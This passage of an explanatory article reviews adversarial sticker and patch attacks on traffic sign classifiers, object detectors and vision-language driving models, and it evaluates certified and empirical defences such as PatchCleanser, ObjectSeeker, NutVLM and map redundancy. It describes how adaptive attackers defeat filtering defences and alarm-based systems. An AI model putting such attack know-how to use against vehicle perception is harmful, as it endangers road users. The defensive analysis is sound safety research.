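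*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests printed patches on a real sign, but only on classifiers. The researchers stuck two bars computed with RP2 on a 35 mph speed limit sign, covering about 19% of its surface, and photographed it from four distances up to 4.6 metres. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with the paper's method did so in 12. A classifier's errors can't show whether a driving model would leave the sign out of its reasoning.

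The evidence on computed patches in general is also inconsistent. Burbano and colleagues tested them on a drone landing task, with white-box access to the LLaVA model. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. The bus shelter patch covered less than 1% of the image when the car had to decide, yet patches of this kind produced unsafe recommendations in about 70% of frames.

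The models and tasks differed, but the range of scenes may matter more. The drone patch had to work across many images, while the bus shelter patch only had to work in one simulated street. A sticker on a stop sign would also have to work as the view changed, and it would be smaller than the bus shelter patch. The 70% rate is therefore probably a poor guide to how often a sticker would succeed.

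## Which defences keep a sign visible to the model?

The defences with the best evidence rely on the patch being confined to a small area. They make several copies of the image, each with a different part covered, so that at least one copy no longer contains the patch. For classifiers, one such method comes with a proof that no patch of a stated size can change the answer on certain images. The proofs for detectors, which can miss a sign altogether, cover far fewer cases.

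### Masking every possible position

The defence in *PatchCleanser* works with any classifier. It assumes the attacker adds one patch, with any content and in any position, up to a size the defender fixes in advance. It blanks out one square of the image at a time and runs the classifier on each masked copy.

Every possible patch has to lie completely inside at least one mask. If p is the width of the patch and s is the step from one mask to the next, each mask needs a width of:

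m = p + s − 1

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* applies this to images of German signs, 128 pixels wide, and patches of 20 by 20 pixels. With a step of 19, the masks are 20 + 19 − 1 = 38 pixels wide. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 37 and the next covers pixels 19 to 56. A patch that starts at pixel 18 ends at pixel 37, so it fits inside the first mask, and a patch that starts at pixel 19 fits inside the second. Six masks span the width and six span the height, so 36 masks cover all 11,881 possible patch positions.

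The software then works in up to three steps:

1. It runs the classifier on all 36 masked copies. If they all give the same label, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each copy whose label differs from the most common one and adds every mask in the set as a second mask. If the label stays the same under all the second masks, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label survives this test, it returns the most common label.

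Suppose a patch makes a classifier read a 100 km/h sign as 120 (the counts are invented). The classifier reads 33 of the 36 masked copies as "120". It reads the two copies whose masks cover the whole patch as "100", and the one copy whose mask covers only part of the patch as "80". When the software adds second masks to the "80" copy, one of them covers the rest of the patch and the label changes to "100", so the software discards "80". The "100" copies keep their label under every second mask, so the software returns "100".

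### Why agreement on all pairs is a proof

To find out whether an image has a guarantee, a tester runs the classifier on the unpatched image with each mask alone and with every pair of masks. The 36 masks form 630 pairs, so the test takes 666 predictions. If all 666 are correct, no patch of the assumed size can make the defence return a wrong label for that image.

The proof starts from the mask that covers the attacker's patch completely, which I'll call mask A. With mask A in place, the patched image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the classifier's answer is correct. The defence could return a wrong label in only three ways, and mask A rules out each of them:

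- All 36 copies could agree on a wrong label. But the copy with mask A gives the correct one.
- A wrong minority label could survive every second mask. But mask A is one of the second masks, and adding it brings back the correct label.
- The most common label could be wrong, with no minority label surviving. But then the correct answer from mask A is a minority label, and it survives because every pair that includes mask A is among the 666 correct predictions.

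This argument doesn't depend on how the attacker computed the patch, so it also holds against an attacker who knows every detail of the classifier and the defence. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass, and it is a lower limit on accuracy under attack. However, the test requires the correct label, so it can't be used on the road to check whether the guarantee covers the image a car is processing.

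On ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, the best version of the defence labelled 83.9% of unattacked images correctly and certified 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. Two separate patches are harder to defend against than one. In a smaller test, certified accuracy was 63.2% for a single 2% patch and 45.8% for two patches of 1% each. This matters for signs because the early stop sign stickers were several separate rectangles. The guarantee fails if the real patch is larger than the defender assumed.

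The extra predictions take time. With 36 masks, the defence needed 672 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels 9 metres. With fewer masks it needed only 79 milliseconds, but each mask had to be larger and hid more of the picture, and certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. *PatchCURE* (2023) extends the method by masking the values inside a network instead of the pixels, so the layers before the masks need to run only once.

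### What a mask hides on a traffic sign

Masking a square of a speed limit sign can cover the digits and make 30, 50 and 80 look alike, whereas a dog is usually still recognisable in a photograph with a square missing. In the traffic sign preprint's test with a small network, masks at the edge of the image caused error rates of about 3%, but each of the four central masks caused 50% to 59%. The defence certified none of the 651 speed limit images.

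The preprint's remedy is to train the classifier on images with two masks already in place. The training program draws both masks from the defence's own set, and in half of the cases it takes one of them from the middle of the image. The defence itself stays the same, so the proof still applies. These are the results for the larger network, ResNet-50:

| Share of test images | Normal training | Mask-aware training |
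|---|---|---|
| Correct without a patch, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Correct without a patch, with defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Correct with a patch, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Correct with a patch, with defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |

With normal training, the defence made the classifier slightly worse under attack, because the masks caused more errors than they prevented. Mask-aware training raised certified accuracy by 55 percentage points but lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 2.4 points. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already improved the same defence for ordinary photographs by training on masked images.

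The test used 2,000 of the 12,630 available images, and each network was trained only once. A gain of 55 points is too large to be due to chance, but the small loss on unattacked images is less certain. The patches were digital and designed to fool the undefended classifier, so an attacker who designed patches against the defence might push accuracy below 85.7%, though not below 60.0% with patches of this size.

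The assumed patch size is small. If a 36-inch sign filled the whole image, a 20-pixel patch would be 5.6 inches wide. The smallest patch that Hingun's group tested on street photographs was 10 inches wide and had about three times the area.

This guarantee also covers only misreading, because the test images were crops that already contained a sign. If a sticker hides the sign from a car's detector, the certified classifier never receives a crop of it.

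*PatchDEMUX* (2025) is slightly more relevant to hidden signs because it extends double masking to models that give an image several labels. Such a model could label a scene as containing a stop sign, but driving also requires locating the sign and determining whether it applies to the car's lane.

### Certified detection

A certified detector must provably keep at least one box for the sign in its output. DetectorGuard, the earliest such defence, raises an alarm when it finds evidence that a patch has hidden an object. It guarantees either a detection or an alarm, but not a correct label. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that recovers the hidden object instead of raising an alarm.

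ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector twice, blanking out a different side each time. The detector therefore runs on 120 masked copies, plus the full image. A patch of any shape lies entirely on one side of some of these lines. If enough of the sign lies on the other side, the detector can find that part without interference from the patch. Unlike the defence for classifiers, ObjectSeeker doesn't need to assume a patch size when it runs.

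One object can produce dozens of boxes this way, so the software has to remove duplicates without giving the attacker a way to remove the sign. It drops a box from a masked copy only if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box with the same label from the full image. The full-image box then stays in the output, so the object remains detected. The software merges the remaining boxes that overlap. The final output always includes a box that covers more than this share of the sign:

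(0.6 × area of the masked copy's box − area of that box outside the sign) / area of the sign

Suppose a sign takes up 40 by 40 pixels, or 1,600, and the detector finds a 1,000-pixel part of it in a copy without the patch. The guaranteed overlap is 600 / 1,600, or 37.5%. In the main tests, any overlap above zero counted as a success. That may be enough for a car to detect a stop sign ahead, but a classifier that had to read a speed limit from such a box could still fail.

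Xiang and colleagues tested the defence on COCO with a detector called YOLOR, set to find 60% of the objects in unattacked images. The attacker could use one square patch covering 1% of the image. The table shows the share of all objects with a guarantee:

| Position of the patch | ObjectSeeker, with correct label | ObjectSeeker, any label | DetectorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 41.5% | 44.6% | 13.7% |
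| Near the object | 28.8% | 31.8% | 8.0% |
| On the object | 15.5% | 18.1% | 3.0% |

"Far" means a gap of more than a tenth of the image's width and height. A sticker on a sign belongs in the bottom row, where the guarantee covers only about a quarter of the objects the detector finds without an attack. The defence is better suited to patches on billboards or other vehicles. On another dataset, the guarantees for patches beside the object hardly changed as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image.

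These averages cover many kinds of object and don't translate directly to traffic signs. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a 1% patch is 144 pixels wide and would completely cover a sign 120 pixels wide. No detector could find a sign under that patch, so the bottom row is too pessimistic for a small sticker.

But small signs cause a different problem. In such a frame, the vertical lines are about 62 pixels apart and the horizontal ones about 35. Usually only one horizontal and at most one vertical line would cross a sign 40 pixels wide. An attacker could place a sticker over the point where the two lines cross. Every mask that removed the whole sticker would then remove the whole sign, so the defence could give no guarantee. More lines would help, but each one adds two detector runs.

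ObjectSeeker lowered average precision on unattacked COCO images only slightly, from 70.3% to 69.3%. Its main drawback is the computation it needs. With eight graphics processors and further optimisation, it could process 25 images a second, but on photographs much smaller than a car's camera frames. DetectorGuard only about doubles the running time, but it raised a false alarm on 2.4% of unattacked COCO images. At 20 frames a second, that would be a false alarm about every two seconds.

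Attackers can also exploit a defence's alarms. Minority Reports, a masking defence for classifiers, certified 74.3% of ImageNet images because it only has to detect an attack, not recover the right label. But an attacker can make it raise an alarm every time. A patch beside an open road could then stop a car that brakes at each alarm, and the guarantee is useless if the car ignores alarms. ObjectSeeker avoids alarms, but a false sign detected in any of its 121 runs may end up in the output, so it could help attackers make nonexistent signs appear.

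### Defences without a guarantee

Most other defences are empirical, meaning researchers have shown that they work against particular attacks but haven't proved that they work against every attack. They usually need much less computation.

Patch-aware training is the simplest defence for a car maker because it adds no computation while the car is driving. Wu's group trained sign classifiers with adversarial rectangles, which protected them far better than training against global perturbations did. Shua and colleagues later used the same method on seven kinds of sign. Their ResNet classified 95.81% of unattacked signs correctly, and 67.53% after an attack with four stickers that together covered about 5% of the image. MobileNet, a smaller network, classified only 45.28% correctly under attack.

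The model was trained on single rectangular patches, which only partly protected it against a different arrangement. The four stickers were more effective against it than one rectangle of the same total area. Detectors can also be trained with patches, as they were in PBCAT for detecting people, but that training doesn't provide a certificate for traffic signs.

Other defences are meant to find and remove the patch. Local Gradients Smoothing detects areas with unusually strong changes between neighbouring pixels and smooths them. This should remove much of a noisy patch and leave a plain road or sky almost untouched. Digital watermarking, another early defence, is meant to locate the patch and cover it.

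In an adaptive attack, the attacker puts the defence's filter between the patched image and the model and computes a patch that still works after filtering. If the filter removes sharp edges, the attacker's search will tend towards smoother patterns, which attackers prefer anyway. According to *PatchCleanser*, Chiang's group showed that Local Gradients Smoothing and digital watermarking both failed against an attacker who knew the defence.

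A good result against patches computed for an undefended model is weak evidence that a defence works. It may still be relevant when an attacker puts up a sticker without knowing what software passing cars use. But a manufacturer can't rely on keeping the defence secret for the life of a car, since an attacker can buy the car and study it.

### Redesigning the signs

Shua and colleagues looked for traffic signs that are harder to attack. They kept each sign's outer shape and changed the symbol inside and its colour. For each of seven signs, they collected five alternative symbols, trained models on each version and kept the symbol that gave the best accuracy under attack. They then adjusted the colours in small steps while continuing to train the model, so that signs and model adapted to each other.

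They repeated the process for two attackers. The digital attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255, and the "physical" attacker could add four stickers covering about 5% of the image. Each attacker led to a different set of signs. All the models had training against the attack in question:

| Model and attack | Current signs, no attack | Current signs, attacked | New signs, no attack | New signs, attacked |
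|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, digital | 87.84% | 49.25% | 93.47% | 74.43% |
| ResNet, physical | 95.81% | 67.53% | 97.11% | 83.86% |
| MobileNet, digital | 77.29% | 28.09% | 89.33% | 60.58% |
| MobileNet, physical | 92.50% | 45.28% | 95.58% | 69.86% |

The new signs improved accuracy with and without an attack, which is unusual for a defence. Most of the gain came from the colours. Random colours did worse than new symbols alone, and so did seven strongly different colours assigned at random, so making the signs more colourful wasn't enough.

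People could still read the new signs. In a study with 108 participants, average accuracy was 94% for current signs, 93% for signs designed to resist stickers and 90% for signs designed to resist the digital attack. But participants saw a legend first and had unlimited time, so the study doesn't show how quickly a driver would recognise an unfamiliar sign at speed.

The "physical" attack was only simulated, using synthetic images. Shua and colleagues argue that printing would weaken the stickers, which would make their results a lower limit. That is plausible for ordinary stickers, but the retroreflective patches by Tsuruoka's group sometimes worked better on a real sign than in simulation. Paint also fades, and a defence based on colour may be less effective in poor light.

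The tests didn't include a stop sign or a detector. A stop sign has a shape and colour that set it apart from other signs, so a redesign may offer less protection against hiding than these results suggest. A country would also have to replace its signs while older cars, trained on the old designs, were still on the road. Shua and colleagues say the method isn't ready for use.

### Telling patches from global noise

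NutVLM, the defence that Peng and colleagues built for vision-language driving models, first identifies the type of attack. It covers patches with grey. For global perturbations, it adds words to the model's prompt to steer the model back towards the relevant parts of the scene.

It tells the attacks apart by the errors in a reconstruction of the image, which the software measures block by block. A high overall error suggests an attack. The software then calculates how concentrated the error is:

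concentration = C × (1 − H)^0.8

C is the share of the total error in the largest connected group of high-error blocks. H measures how evenly the error is spread, from 0 if it is all in one block to 1 if every block has the same error. In an image with 100 blocks, if all the error is spread evenly over ten neighbouring blocks, C is 1 and H is 0.5, so the concentration is about 0.57. If the error is equal in all 100 blocks, H is 1 and the concentration is zero.

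The software treats an image as attacked if either its overall error or the concentration of that error is above a limit. It then uses a second, lower limit on concentration to decide whether the attack is a patch. An image with a low overall error counts as attacked only if its concentration is above the first limit, and any such image is also above the second limit, so it always counts as patched. The software therefore never classifies a very faint global perturbation as global.

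NutVLM also misclassifies real patches. On APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches, it recognised 85.6% as attacked but only 59.8% as containing a patch. It therefore treated about a quarter of the photographs for global noise, which leaves the patch in place. On a set of global perturbations, it recognised 85.75% as attacked and 74.8% as global.

Peng and colleagues also pasted patches onto traffic signs in driving videos and asked the Dolphins model about the signs. Another language model scored the answers:

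| Strength of the attack | No defence | NutVLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.57 | 56.07 |
| 1 | 52.46 | 58.82 |
| 2 | 52.36 | 56.86 |
| 3 | 51.14 | 56.14 |
| 4 (strongest) | 50.86 | 53.64 |

The defended model scored higher at every level, by 3.83 points on average. But even the strongest attack lowered the undefended model's score by less than 5 points, so there was little lost performance to recover. The defended model also scored almost 3 points higher under the weakest attack than with no attack, which suggests that differences of a few points may be partly chance. The scores don't measure how often the model missed a sign.

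The separate treatment for global attacks has even less support. The paper gives it an average score of 44.99, compared with 44.80 for covering blocks with grey. But the paper reports two scores for it at the weakest attack level, 46.83 and 45.71. Using the lower score reduces the average to 44.77, so the extra step has no clear benefit.

The whole system processed 0.44 frames a second, or one every 2.3 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels about 30 metres in that time. Most of the delay comes from the driving model, as the speed was 0.46 frames a second without the added instructions. None of the attacks in the paper was designed to defeat NutVLM itself. An attacker targeting it might try a patch that spreads its reconstruction error widely enough to pass as global noise.

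### What the rest of the car can contribute

A car can check several frames or use information that doesn't depend on seeing the sign. These safeguards work without proving anything about the model, but each leaves some cases unprotected.

Remembering earlier detections helps only if the car gets a good view of the sign in time to brake. It may also preserve false detections.

A car can use map data to identify a stop sign that its camera misses. For a permanent sign on an up-to-date map, this may be the strongest protection, because a patch on the sign doesn't change the map. But the map won't include a temporary sign put up that morning, and it may be wrong about a new junction or a recently changed speed limit. The car also needs a rule for when the map and camera disagree. If it always stops where the map shows a stop sign, it will sometimes stop where a crew has removed one, but if it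 relies on the camera instead, a hiding attack still works.

An attacker can target signs that are likely to be missing from the map. Suppose a patch hides a sign on half of all approaches and 5% of signs are missing from the map (both numbers are invented). If the two failures were independent, the car would miss 2.5% of the patched signs. But an attacker can pick a temporary sign, which often protects road workers and is probably not on the map. If it isn't, the car would miss it half the time.

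If there is a film on one camera's lens, a second camera with a view of the same sign could reveal the problem. A sticker on the sign appears in every camera's image, so if all the cameras use the same detector, they may all miss the sign. Two detectors with different training would give a better check, since a patch that fools one often doesn't fool the other. An attacker with access to both detectors could still compute one patch to fool them both.

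A car can also respond to other evidence of a junction, such as a painted stop line or vehicles crossing ahead. This may prevent a collision even if the car never detects the sign. It helps less at a quiet junction where a parked lorry hides crossing traffic, which is the kind of place where a stop sign matters most.

The EU's General Safety Regulation adds some redundancy for speed limits. Since July 2024, it has required all new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers or makes the accelerator harder to press when they exceed the limit. The regulation allows this function to get the limit from cameras, map data or both, so a car that uses both can still warn the driver if a patch hides a permanent speed limit sign. If the patch hides a temporary limit that isn't on the map, the car could keep showing the old, higher one. Drivers can override the function or switch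 it off, and it doesn't cover stop signs.
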